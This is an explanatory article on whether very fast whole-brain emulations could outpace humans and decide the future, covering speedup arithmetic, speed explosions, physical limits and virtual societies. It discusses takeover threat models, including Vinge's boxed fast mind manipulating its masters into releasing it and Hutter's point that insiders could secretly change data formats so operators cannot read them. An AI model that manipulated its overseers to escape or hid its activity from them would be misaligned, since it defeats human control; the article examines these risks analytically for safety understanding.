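# Whether very fast emulated minds would leave the outside world behind and decide its future

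## What emulated minds are, and the argument about speed

Whole brain emulation, or mind uploading, is a hypothetical technology for copying a particular human brain into software. The copy, called an emulation or an upload, would think and act as the original person would. No human emulation exists. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that no method can yet record the individual firings of nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

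Chemistry limits the speed of a living brain, but an emulation runs as fast as its computer allows, so it might run thousands or even millions of times faster than the person it came from. Some writers infer that such a mind would see the outside world as almost frozen, and that a group of them could settle the future before anyone outside reacts. The minds in this argument are no cleverer than the people they came from. This distinguishes the argument from the better-known worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a designed or trained system that matches people across most mental work and might go on to surpass them.

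### From a brain to a program

Zanichelli and colleagues take their definitions from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that divides the job into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model on a computer. To scan a brain, technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice under a microscope. The consensus at a 2007 workshop in Oxford was that the images would have to resolve blocks of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Scanning at this resolution with today's methods destroys the brain. Software would then trace the cells through the stack of images, find the connections between them and estimate how each cell behaves. Finally, a computer would calculate, moment by moment, how every part of the model responds to its neighbours. The model also needs a simulated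 body, and perhaps simulated surroundings.

To emulate a brain, engineers would need a complete inventory of its small parts and rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next, but not a theory of how the brain produces thought. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) likened uploading to "porting" software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine without rewriting it. A programmer who knows the language of the old program can port it without understanding what the program does.

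The plan rests on Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption that there is some level of detail, perhaps the single synapse, below which a simpler rule can capture whatever effect the finer chemistry has on behaviour. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's later book on machine intelligence, the physicist Richard Jones thinks a model would have to go down to the level of molecules, and that this puts the project out of reach. The argument about speed assumes a working emulation and concerns what would follow from it.

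### How an emulation differs from other AI

Today's AI systems learn from text, images and practice. They may produce what a person would produce, but they aren't built by copying a particular person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call a system a simulation if it matches a person's outputs, and an emulation only if it also matches the inner causes of those outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

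Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes AGI built from the ground up, AGI based loosely on principles of the human brain, and whole brain emulation. A system of the second kind might use a few of the brain's methods and still be very unlike a human being. A faithful emulation would start with a particular person's memories, skills and motives, which is why the scenarios in this literature tend to read like stories about people, with loyalties, boredom and ambition.

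### Why software can run fast, stop and start again

Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful if it behaves as the original would, "possibly with a speed difference". The reason speed can vary lies in how the model runs. In their notation the state of the model at one step is *x(t)*, and the computer finds the next state with a rule:

*x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*

Here *I* stands for sensory input. The rule does not depend on how fast the steps are run. Suppose each step covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, so that 10,000 steps make up one second of experience. A computer that runs 10,000 steps per second runs the mind at ordinary human speed. One that runs ten million steps per second runs it a thousand times faster. The mind can notice the difference only by observing the outside world, because *I* still arrives from there at its usual pace.

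Each step of an emulation depends on the one before, and the machines running it have to exchange results at every step, so adding more machines cannot increase its speed without limit. Zanichelli and colleagues note that memory and the links between processors now limit simulations of mammal-sized brains more than raw processing power does.

An emulated mind could also be paused, restored and copied like other software, because at any moment it is a very long list of numbers. An operator could pause the mind by storing the list and halting the computer. On waking, the mind would notice only that the clocks had jumped. Loading an old list would restore the person as of that date, and loading it on a second computer would make a second person. Hanson pointed out that the two would be identical at first and then diverge as their experiences differed. Neither would need raising or schooling,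 so a copy of a contract lawyer could start work the same day if someone had paid for the hardware.

Some supposed advantages of digital minds apply less well to emulations. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* includes freedom from fatigue, since brains tire after a few hours of work and microprocessors do not. But a faithful copy of a brain that tires will also tire, after a few hours of its own subjective time. To avoid this, its operator would have to alter the model or repeatedly restore a rested version, losing whatever the tired one had learned.

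Speed and copying are easy to confuse. A thousand copies running at ordinary speed can do a thousand days' work in a day if the work can be divided, but each copy has only a day to think about any one problem. A single mind running a thousand times faster has nearly three years of thinking time in the same day. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists speed among the advantages of hardware, copying among the advantages of co-operation, and self-improvement in a separate category.

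### The speedup factor

The speedup factor, written *k*, is the number of seconds a mind experiences for each second on an ordinary clock. Clock time is time as the outside world measures it, and subjective time is time as the emulation lives it. While *k* stays constant,

*subjective time = k × clock time*

An ordinary person has a *k* of 1. A paused emulation has a *k* of 0, and early emulations on weak computers might well run below 1. The table gives the subjective length of a clock second, hour and day at four higher values.

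| Speedup factor (*k*) | One clock second | One clock hour | One clock day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10 hours | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 6 weeks | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 14 months | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 114 years | 2,700 years |

The best-known illustrations come from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces. Bostrom wrote that an emulation with a speedup of 10,000 could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. With a speedup of a million, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures agree with the table, since four hours at 10,000 come to about four and a half years, and eight hours at a million come to a little over 900. He also described a friend's dropped teacup sinking toward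 the carpet for several hours, which is too long. A cup that falls one metre lands in just under half a second, or about an hour and a quarter at a speedup of 10,000.

### The argument, step by step

The case for worrying about speed alone runs roughly as follows.

1. Engineers make a working emulation of a human being.
2. They run it, and others like it, at a very high speedup factor.
3. To these minds the outside world looks almost still.
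4. Conversation with people outside becomes so slow that the fast minds give it up, and people outside can no longer follow what the fast minds do.
5. The fast minds can plan, invent and act in the gap between any event and the human response to it, so they decide what happens.
6. Nothing in steps 1 to 5 requires a mind cleverer than a person.

Steps 3, 4 and 5 are separate claims. Step 3 is about perception and is almost a matter of arithmetic. Hanson noted in 1994 that the world would seem "more sluggish" to a fast upload. He said this would apply to computers too, and that communication delays would make the Earth feel bigger. Light takes about a fifteenth of a second to reach the far side of the planet. At a *k* of 1,000,000, that would feel like more than eighteen hours, so an emulation in London would wait a day and a half for the fastest possible reply from New Zealand, even from an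 equally fast mind.

The claim about isolation in step 4 is about behavior. A sentence that takes five seconds to speak lasts 83 minutes for a listener at a *k* of 1,000 and 58 days for a listener at 1,000,000. A person outside would also need 2.7 years to hear one clock day of talk among emulations at a *k* of 1,000. Whether contact breaks down depends on what the fast minds want and on whether anyone slows down or writes summaries.

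Step 5 makes a claim about control, which requires both time to think and a way to act, such as money, machines, or people who follow instructions. AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* lists the two dangers separately. One is that a speedup of thousands of times might let an emulation gather a great deal of power, which has tended to corrupt people. The other is that high speed might make it hard to deal with normal-speed humans.

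The claim about perception can be true while the claims about isolation and control are false. An emulation running at a *k* of 10,000 that watches a street through a camera, with no way to send anything out, would see a nearly frozen world and decide nothing in it. Another emulation might do a company's accounts at high speed but drop to a *k* of 1 whenever a client rings. It would also see the world stand still, yet it would stay in touch with people outside. Isolation and control can also occur without each other. A society of fast minds might lose all interest in the outside world and leave it alone, and a fast staff in daily contact with its employers might still end up making all their decisions for them.

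### What "early-stage" means

The argument about speed concerns an "early-stage" danger, one that would come before any mind is cleverer than a person or has improved itself. Writers on AI risk often place the great danger later, after a machine has become far more capable than people. They usually expect this to happen through an intelligence explosion, in which minds design more capable minds, which then do the same.

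Bostrom calls a fast emulation a "speed superintelligence", which can be confusing because he uses "superintelligence" both for minds that are merely faster and for minds that are better. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of his book, illustrates the better kind with the gap between other animals and humans. Extra time does not close that gap, so a chimpanzee given a thousand years would still not draft a contract. An emulation of an average lawyer given a thousand years would draft many contracts and might become very learned, but its brain would have the same design as before.

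The early stage might not last. Bostrom thinks each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so fast minds might use their extra years to design cleverer ones. They might also design faster computers to run on, which would speed up their design work in turn. This loop is known as a speed explosion. The early-stage argument requires neither development, only ordinary human ability at a high enough *k*.

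One attempt to sort AI disasters by stage does discuss uploads. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks; young AI, which is slightly above human level and already improving itself; and mature AI, which begins when one system becomes a singleton, a single decision-maker with lasting control over the whole world. Uploads come up in their discussion of the narrow stage, under human-level AI that does not improve itself. The authors imagine that someone reaches human level, perhaps by uploading, while technical difficulties or a permanent ban hold back anything superhuman. (Their summary table files human-level AI one stage later, with young AI.)

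The text places uploads early but does not give speed as the reason to fear them. Turchin and Denkenberger expect human-level AI in general to bring much the same dangers as narrow AI: sophisticated computer viruses, faster progress in dangerous science, and a robotic economy that replaces people. They single out one danger for uploads, that the copies might be philosophical zombies, which act like people but feel nothing. A fully uploaded world would then look happy but contain no conscious beings. They rate this risk as low, and add that uploads might differ slightly from their originals in experience, values or behaviour.

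They come closest to the early-stage argument in a passage on AI that gains the ability to take over the world without first improving itself. They mention weapons and skill at strategic games as means. They expect this advantage to be much smaller than a superintelligence's, and think that using it might take an actual war. *A Map*, a 2015 blog post that uses the same stages, was even more doubtful and called human extinction through AI before self-improvement "unlikely".

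## One person running a million times faster

The simplest version of the argument needs one upload and one fast computer. A member of a mailing list for futurists hoped to get into space, perhaps as an uploaded copy, before the "singularity", when machine minds take over technical progress and it speeds up beyond human control. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), then 19 and later one of the best-known writers to warn about AI, replied in *Re: Interesting Pieces of the Future* that the first upload would bring the singularity with it, because "you just speed up the uploadee".

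He did not expect this to happen. In the same message he called uploading "an order of magnitude more difficult" than writing a mind from scratch. He thought that, at the rate of progress at the time, uploading one person would take until about 2040 and require an effort like the Manhattan Project, and that AI would have transformed the world a decade earlier. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, though through training on data rather than the hand-written design he had in mind. His word "just" also leaves out most of the difficulty the uploadee would face.

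### The view from inside

Bostrom's falling teacup gives a fair picture of such a person's world, even though the fall would last only about an hour at a *k* of 10,000. *On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces the passage, in which the fast mind has time to order a new cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. The friend who dropped the cup needs about a fifth of a second to react, so his face would show nothing for the first half hour.

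The outside world would look dark to a very fast mind. A camera that feeds a mind at a *k* of 10,000 has to take 10,000 times as many pictures per clock second, so each picture gathers a ten-thousandth of the light. An ordinary lit room would look about as dark as a garden under a full moon. At a *k* of 1,000,000, it would look darker than a clear, moonless night. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018), a paper on the limits and effects of fast computing, makes the general point that the world is "dim and noisy" to a fast sensor. Brighter lamps and bigger lenses would help, but someone outside would have to install them.

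*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) compares a fast mind to a person locked at home with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who did much to popularise the word "singularity", had little doubt that within some years, as the prisoner experienced time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally bring about their release.

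Three years at that speed take about a minute and a half on the masters' clock, so Vinge's prisoner can spend a year on the wording of one sentence. But speed gives the prisoner no extra chances to learn how the masters respond. If they take a minute to read the message and type an answer, the prisoner waits nearly two years for the first reply. If they go home for the night, the wait is more than a thousand years.

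Running this fast might also harm the person. At a *k* of 1,000,000, an 80-year lifetime passes in 42 minutes. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out "in a few weeks of outside time". That is generous, because three weeks would be more than 57,000 subjective years. People in solitary confinement often deteriorate within weeks, and a lone upload would have spent two weeks alone after 1.2 seconds. Its operators could slow it down so that it had company, or keep restoring a fresh copy, but either remedy would lose some of the advantage of its speed.

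### The speed explosion

Speeding up one person once produces a fast person. To get from there to a singularity, speed has to produce more speed.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, worked out an early version of this loop. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supposed that machines as able as human computer scientists would join the work of making computers cheaper. He wrote two equations:

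*dc/dt = R x*

*d(ln x)/dt = A c*

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and it starts at 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is *x*, which also starts at 1, and *R* is the rate of spending on artificial scientists. In the first equation money buys new researchers, and buys more of them when computing is cheap. In the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would halve the price of computing every four years, his estimate of the trend at the time. Together the equations give

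*dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R*

Something that grows in proportion to the square of its size reaches infinity on a particular date, whereas something that grows in proportion to its size grows exponentially and is finite on every date. If *R* is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting prices would buy a second community as large as the human one, that date comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the spending it comes after 11 years. With a hundredth it comes after a little over 21, which is less than five times as long as with full spending.

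Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities of this kind usually mean the equations have broken down, and he expected the community to grow about a hundredfold in the 11 years. His researchers become more numerous over time but do not think any faster. The philosopher David Chalmers nonetheless credits him with the argument for a speed explosion. Solomonoff's argument about numbers converts easily into one about speed, because 10,000 researchers, his figure for the whole community, put in as many hours as one researcher at a *k* of 10,000.

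Yudkowsky's version, in a 1996 essay that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes, is about speed proper. It assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of work, and that the years that count are the subjective years of whoever is doing the work. Once the workers run on the computers they design, each doubling halves the clock time that the next one needs. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the total is

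*2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years*

The speed would become infinite after four clock years. The twentieth doubling, which takes the workers past a *k* of 1,000,000, would last two minutes and end two minutes before that point.

Robin Hanson objected on the mailing list where Yudkowsky had been defending the idea. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Hanson (1996) wrote that computer power "does not equal smartness" and that the claim that it doubles every two subjective years needed an argument. A reply later that day answered the first point by saying that the scenario starts with machines that already match human intelligence, and that "advances in speed alone" would be enough from there. The second point is harder to answer. The two-year doubling time described an industry with factories, suppliers and paying customers, and nobody had measured how much of that pace came from thought. Leitl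 (1996), in the same thread, disputed the doubling rate itself. He thought computing was already close to saturation and that the speed at which chips could fetch data from memory was hardly rising. He was too pessimistic about total computing power, which kept growing for decades. But processor clock speeds did level off in the mid-2000s, and a single fast mind depends far more on clock speed than on the number of processors.

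Suppose now that the designers need half a year of clock time to build each generation of chips, however fast they think. That is optimistic, since a new chip factory takes years to build. The table compares the two cases.

| Doublings completed | Speedup factor (*k*) | Clock time for the latest design work | Total if building takes no time | Total with half a year of building each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
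| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 4 | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years |
| 5 | 32 | 6.5 weeks | 3.9 years | 6.4 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 34 hours | just under 4 years | 9 years |
| 20 | about 1,050,000 | 2 minutes | 4 years, less 2 minutes | 14 years |

Ten doublings now take nine years, and speed never becomes infinite. Design time shrinks toward zero while building time stays at six months, so speed ends up doubling every six months. Computer scientists call the general pattern Amdahl's law: the part of a job that does not speed up comes to limit the whole. At a *k* of 1,024, the designers would experience two years of work on each design and then five centuries of waiting for the factory.

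This does not make the loop harmless, because a *k* that doubles every six months still reaches a million in 14 years. The infinity also comes back if building time can keep falling. If each factory took just 10 per cent less time to build than the last, the waits would add up to five years and the infinity would come in year nine. So the dispute is about whether building has a minimum time, in days or months, that no amount of thought can remove.

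Two years after the essay, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* that the scenario "does not describe a plausible situation" and that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback. The essay's extrapolation gave a singularity in 2021, and Chalmers notes that by 2010 the essay was labelled "obsolete".

Yudkowsky (2008) returns to the idea a decade later in *Sustained Strong Recursion* and states his assumptions openly. He asks what would happen if Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future. He thinks progress would speed up only slightly, and that chips might improve every seventeen months instead of every eighteen. If the engineers were uploads running on those chips, the new computers would speed up their progress 64 times. This result requires him to upload the customers and investors too, and to give everyone fast robot hands and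 fast sensors. Assuming fast hands removes the half-year of building. He says the scenario is not realistic, and adds that if hands and sensors were the limit, the speed of progress would depend on how fast they improved. The scenario is very different from that of a lone upload who relies on ordinary factories outside.

### How fast a brain model could run

*Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's estimate that electronic components work about ten million times faster than neurons, and that signals travel about two million times faster between components than between neurons. The first figure compares a neuron, which can fire perhaps 200 times a second, with a processor whose clock ticks a few billion times a second.

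A processor needs more than one tick to simulate a neuron's activity, so these numbers do not imply a *k* of ten million. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, the classic mathematical description of how a nerve cell fires, takes about 1,200 arithmetic operations to simulate one millisecond. A processor that ticks three billion times a second and does one operation per tick would simulate a single patch of one cell 2,500 times faster than real time. Cruder models need only a dozen or so operations per millisecond, which brings the speedup above 200,000, but nobody yet knows how crude the models can be before the emulation is no longer the same person. Purpose-built circuits could go faster still by doing many operations at once.

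Heat is a harder problem. Each time a switch on a chip flips, a little electrical energy turns into heat, so doubling the number of flips per second at least doubles the heat. The increase is usually larger, because faster switching usually needs a higher voltage. Heat is the main reason clock speeds stopped rising.

A living brain runs on about 20 watts. An emulation exactly as efficient as the brain would need 20 megawatts to run a million times faster, enough for a small town. Present computers are much less efficient. A fairly detailed model might divide the brain into 10¹⁵ small compartments and update each one a thousand times per subjective second, which makes 10¹⁸ updates per second at ordinary human speed. Even if each update took a single operation, a supercomputer of the early 2020s would draw roughly 20 megawatts to run the model at that speed. Running it a million times faster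 would take 20 terawatts, about as much power as all of humanity uses. Chips designed for AI do low-precision arithmetic with perhaps a hundredth of the energy, but one person would still need 200 gigawatts.

One could spread the machine out to cool it, if it were not for the speed of light. Suppose the parts of the model exchange results once per millisecond of brain time. At a *k* of 1,000,000 that millisecond has to fit into one nanosecond of clock time, and light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. Any two parts that must exchange results at every step therefore have to sit within 30 centimetres of each other, and closer in practice, since the calculation uses up part of the nanosecond and signals in optical fibre move at only about 70 per cent of light speed. As a formula,

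*largest k = (length of a step × speed of light) / width of the computer*

For one-millisecond steps the numerator is 300 kilometres, so a computer 30 metres wide cannot exceed a *k* of 10,000, and one 300 metres wide cannot exceed 1,000. If the model needs steps of a tenth of a millisecond, about the time it takes channels in a nerve cell's membrane to open, these limits drop by a factor of ten. The limit is looser for parts of the brain that are far apart or joined by slow nerve fibres. Signals between them take several milliseconds in a living brain, so the computer has more time to deliver them.

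The machine must be large enough to shed its heat but small enough for signals, which can't travel faster than light, to cross it quickly. A cube 30 centimetres wide has just over half a square metre of surface. If it gave off 20 megawatts, each square metre would have to shed about 37 megawatts, more than half of what a square metre of the Sun's surface radiates. Coolant channels through the inside would help, but the 20-megawatt figure already assumes a computer as efficient as a brain.

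None of these obstacles makes fast minds physically impossible. Sandberg puts the ceiling for ordinary matter at around 10¹⁵ switching events per second, the point at which the energy starts to break chemical bonds, and estimates that current computers are about 100,000 times slower than that. He also fitted levelling-off curves to the history of computing and found a 95 per cent probability of at least another 100,000-fold gain in processing per dollar. But that gain could be used to run more minds just as easily as to run faster ones. A *k* of 1,000 looks like a hard engineering problem. With AI chips it would take about 200 megawatts, the draw of a large data centre, and each step would have to finish in a microsecond, about as long as today's fastest networks take to pass one message between machines. The million-fold speedup that Yudkowsky and Vinge describe needs a kind of computer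 that nobody knows how to build.

### The fast dog

Even the perfect computer would only let a mind do more of the same kind of thinking. Vinge raised this objection in the essay that contains his prisoner example. He called a human-level mind on a fast clock "weak superhumanity" and held that "strong superhumanity" would require more than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living, which would take less than nine hours at a *k* of 1,000,000.

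The obvious reply is that a scientist can write down a result, check it and start from there the next day, so a fast scientist's thoughts would build on one another in a way that a fast dog's would not. People have had brains of much the same design for the past thousand years, and in that time they went from the astrolabe to the transistor. It seems arbitrary to accept this but insist that the same kind of brain would get nowhere if it ran faster.

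But millions of people contributed to the thousand years of science. They ran experiments, and each generation dropped some of the previous one's convictions. A single upload would have as many years but no colleagues, and its experiments would run at the pace of the outside world. Its output would fall somewhere between that of Vinge's dog and that of a civilisation, probably nearer the civilisation's in mathematics and software, where work needs little from outside, and much further from it in biology. Vinge's dog is a reason to doubt that a fast mind would soon understand what no human being could. But many of the abilities people fear in a fast mind, such as finding flaws in software or out-planning a rival, are ones clever people already have, so the example doesn't count against them.

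Vinge added that the dog might do better if someone cleverly rewired its mind before speeding it up. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that someone was bound to try altering uploads, too, to make them more intelligent, and he thought discussing "merely faster" minds avoided the hard part of the subject.

Chalmers defines speed and intelligence as independent, so a mind that only gets faster has not become more intelligent. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter makes the same distinction. A speed explosion could therefore happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa. Each machine in a series might be more intelligent than the last but take ten years to design the next, which would be a slow intelligence explosion. In a speed explosion, uploaded engineers might double their own speed twenty times without ever having an idea that an ordinary engineer could not have.

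Chalmers also points out that gains in speed and intelligence would work well together. In his example, a machine somewhat above human level needs two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, and the successor does the same. As in Yudkowsky's series, both quantities pass every limit within four years, if physics allows, but speed grows much faster. After twenty rounds the machine would be about a million times faster and less than seven times as intelligent. Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that intelligence can be multiplied in this way. Yudkowsky's uploadee gets a similar increase in speed but no increase in intelligence.

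## A virtual society that loses touch with the world

A lone upload at a very high *k* would have nobody to talk to, but uploads in a society running at the same speed could talk to each other. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks how life in such a society would look to its members and to everyone else. He suggests picturing an online world such as Second Life, with uploads living in it instead of visiting players. He calls the uploads "insiders" and the ordinary humans who stay behind "outsiders".

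### When everything speeds up together

Suppose the operators of this world keep adding computing power and use all of it to speed everything up equally, including the people, the clocks and the weather. The state *x(t)* now covers the surroundings as well as the minds, so a virtual kettle still takes three virtual minutes to boil. Hutter concludes that the inhabitants, like a single emulation, could detect the change only through a window on the real world. They would see everything outside slow down, including the people, who would seem slower "but not dumber".

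Hutter then lets the speed rise without limit. In Yudkowsky's version of the speed explosion, speed becomes infinite after four clock years, so the inhabitants would live through an endless future before the fourth year was over. They would see the outside world get slower and slower without ever reaching the end of that year. The world would appear to stop altogether only if the speedup were infinite, which Hutter thinks physics will probably rule out. At a steady speedup *k* of 1,000,000, they would still see the Sun rise once every 2,700 subjective years.

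In a reply to Hutter, Chalmers doubts that the speedup would be so even. The virtual world would probably contain some process that had not sped up, and the inhabitants could compare themselves with it. If they relied on a database elsewhere on the internet, for instance, a search that used to take a tenth of a second would feel like more than a day to them.

### What people outside would see

Hutter expects outsiders to lose touch in stages. At first they record the society and play it back in slow motion, with a growing lag. At a *k* of 1,000,000, someone who watched day and night for a year would see only what happened in the first 32 seconds of outside time. Next the recording equipment falls behind. Even a modest video of one inhabitant's surroundings, at a million bits per subjective second, would fill a 20-terabyte disk in under three minutes. After that outsiders could measure only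 coarse quantities such as heat, and Hutter doubts they would still connect these with intelligence. Soon no intelligent exchange is possible, and the society resembles a black hole that people watch from a safe distance.

He supports this with an argument from information theory. A virtual society has good reason to compress its data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. But anyone with the program that unpacks the data can still read them, just as the owner of a home computer can watch a compressed film. The operators of a virtual world would start out with the software that runs it, so they would be unable to read its data only if the inhabitants changed their formats and kept the change secret.

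How much outsiders understood would also depend on how clever the insiders were. Hutter says that if intelligence has a ceiling and humans are not far below it, outsiders could understand slow-motion recordings for as long as their equipment kept up. He thinks humans are probably well below any ceiling. But emulations that are merely fast are no cleverer than people, so their recordings should be about as easy to understand as the history of a foreign country. The difficulty would be the quantity of recordings. Historians face a milder form of this problem with a century of newspapers, and they handle it by sampling and reading summaries.

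In *Hutter on Singularity*, a blog post about the paper, Hanson notes that farming societies changed faster than the foragers around them, and industrial cities changed faster than nearby farmers. Outsiders found faster change harder to follow, but he sees no sharp boundary at which understanding became impossible.

### The price of a conversation

Insiders might choose to keep outsiders informed. Hutter concedes that they could talk in slow motion and supply information as fast as a human brain can absorb it. The table shows how long a fast mind running at full speed would wait during some ordinary dealings.

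| Event outside | Clock time | Wait at *k* = 1,000 | Wait at *k* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short talk | 1 minute | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| A reply the next morning | 12 hours | 16 months | 1,400 years |
| Delivery of new equipment | 6 weeks | 115 years | 115,000 years |

But an emulation could avoid the wait by slowing to a *k* of 1 for the short talk. It would experience the talk as one minute, though its friends would be 1.9 years older when it returned. The society could instead send copies as envoys. A million envoys running at a *k* of 1 would need about as much processing as a single citizen at full speed, though each would need its own memory. If someone outside asked an envoy a hard question, a committee at home could debate it for a subjective year and send back an answer in half a minute.

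This weakens step 4 of the argument about speed, in which fast minds give up on conversation because it is so slow. A society that wanted contact could easily maintain it. But the society might not go on wanting it, since a week of negotiations would last 19,000 subjective years at home, which is longer than people have farmed.

Outsiders could try to close the gap by connecting their brains to computers. Hutter thinks this would work only for a while. The biological part cannot speed up much, so the artificial part would do more and more of the thinking until the brain became unnecessary. He calls this "a gradual way of getting sucked into the inside world".

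### More thought, less news

Hutter argues that when a mind speeds up and its surroundings do not, it reasons more about each observation but has less information for each unit of thought. For example, a warehouse manager who receives one stock report a minute has a minute to consider each report at a *k* of 1. At a *k* of 1,000,000, she has 1.9 subjective years to consider each one, and receives about half a report per subjective year.

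A fast emulated mind receives the same reports at the same moments as a human rival in the same job and has far longer to think about them, so its decisions should be at least as good in the same amount of outside time. The shortage of new information matters because extra thought about the same reports helps less and less. Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information, though he finds this less clear than the opposite limit, on how much information a slow mind can use. The limit would vary with the task. More thinking helps a chess player, who can see the whole board, until the play is perfect, but a poker player could think for a year without learning what cards the others hold.

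In Hutter's virtual society, people would get news of each other at full speed but news of the outside world only slowly. Hutter also notes that they would find it hard or impossible to discover new physics, because the software sets the laws of nature in a virtual world.

### Distance between fast minds

High speed would also put fast minds out of touch with one another. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* (Cannell, 2011), an essay on the forum LessWrong, measures message delays in units of the brain's smallest step, which takes about a millisecond. The delay was more than a billion steps when messengers needed months to cross a continent, and it is a few hundred on the internet. At a *k* of 1,000,000 it would rise above 100 million again, which Cannell likens to the Roman Empire or to America before the telegraph. Light would travel 300 metres per subjective second, about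 the speed of an airliner. A gigabit connection would deliver a thousand bits per subjective second, roughly as many as a home modem did in 1980.

Cannell expects fast cultures to drift apart, as human cultures did when news travelled on foot. He also expects them to live mostly in simulated worlds, because the physical universe will be "too slow and boring".

The Roman comparison makes a *k* of 1,000,000 sound more isolating than it would be. A message around the world today typically takes a quarter of a second, which would feel like three days. Letters between Rome and Egypt often took weeks, yet emperors governed Egypt for centuries. At a *k* of a billion, the same delay would feel like eight years, and one government could hardly rule the whole planet.

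Readers of the essay raised several objections in the comments. A fast mind bored by a long wait could slow down or switch itself off until something happened. Minds far apart could write longer letters, as people did when the post was slow. If even one group preferred to expand into space, it could end up with most of the resources, whatever the others did.

Cannell replied that his case rested on economics, not impatience. A colony at another star would take centuries to double a population, while smaller and faster computers could double it every few years without anyone leaving Earth. One commenter answered that at a million-fold speedup, improvements in computing should soon run out in outside time. The arithmetic supports this. At Yudkowsky's rate, fifty more doublings, a quadrillion-fold gain, would be over within an hour, or in 25 years if each also took half a year to build. Either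 way, a society that wants to keep growing would run out of room for inward growth within a human lifetime.

### Inward and outward explosions

Hutter similarly distinguishes two kinds of growth. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes better and better computers until it reaches "computronium", the best computer physics allows for that amount of matter. In an outward explosion, the computers take up more and more matter without becoming more efficient. He finds the inward kind "interesting" and calls the outward kind "a threat to outsiders". He expects people to compete with the spreading computers for resources, lose, and flee, until the computers spread too fast for anyone to escape.

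The outward explosion is dangerous because its demand for hardware creates a contest for resources, however fast the minds run. More computers of the same quality mostly mean more minds, and Hutter notes that simply adding inhabitants speeds nobody up. A trillion emulations at a *k* of 1 would still need somewhere to put their hardware, and an AGI that wanted ever more hardware would pose the same threat. Speed might help either of them win the contest.

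A virtual society that turns inward may eventually expand into the outside world. Hutter expects virtual people to compete for computing power, and those who try hardest to get it to spread until they make up most of the society. While computers keep improving, the society can gain computing power without taking anything from outsiders. Once they stop improving, it can gain more only by taking in new matter. Hutter allows for exceptions, such as a world with a single inhabitant or one with a government strong enough to restrain everybody.

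Hanson is less sure that outsiders would lose their land. Farmers quickly displaced foragers because farming needs land, but industry has left most farmland alone even as the industrial economy has doubled many times. A faster economy that needed little land might do the same. In the comments on his post, one reader suggested that solar panels would go on cheap land with poor soil. Another thought machines would want a colder planet without oxygen, which corrodes metal.

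Hanson's reassurance is also weaker than it sounds, because he measures time in doublings of the new economy. Hutter cites an earlier estimate by Hanson that an economy of intelligent machines might double every month. At that rate, a farmer given twenty doublings would have less than two years.

### Power, heat and the off switch

Even a society that did not want to expand would need electricity, cooling and spare parts. The engineer Keith Henson, in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, worked out what a town of fast uploads might require. He wanted its residents to be able to chat with at most two subjective seconds of delay. At a *k* of 1,000,000, that limits the town to a sphere 300 metres across. If each person runs on a computer the size of a coffee cup, a single layer of these computers over the sphere's surface holds about 28 million people.

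Henson assumed hardware a thousand times more efficient than the brain, so each resident would need only 20 kilowatts. The town would still draw about 540 gigawatts, more than the United States generates on average. He allowed a litre of water per second for each resident to carry off the heat. That adds up to more than the flow of the Mississippi, and he proposed sinking the town in the deep ocean.

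A town like this could not go unnoticed or ignore its surroundings. Chalmers says more generally that even an inward explosion would probably have effects outside. When a reader asked Cannell whether fast minds might leave slow people alone, he answered that they would spend less time on the outer world but would still want energy and matter from it. He thought many would also care how the Earth was managed, because their simulations "still depend on an outer physical world".

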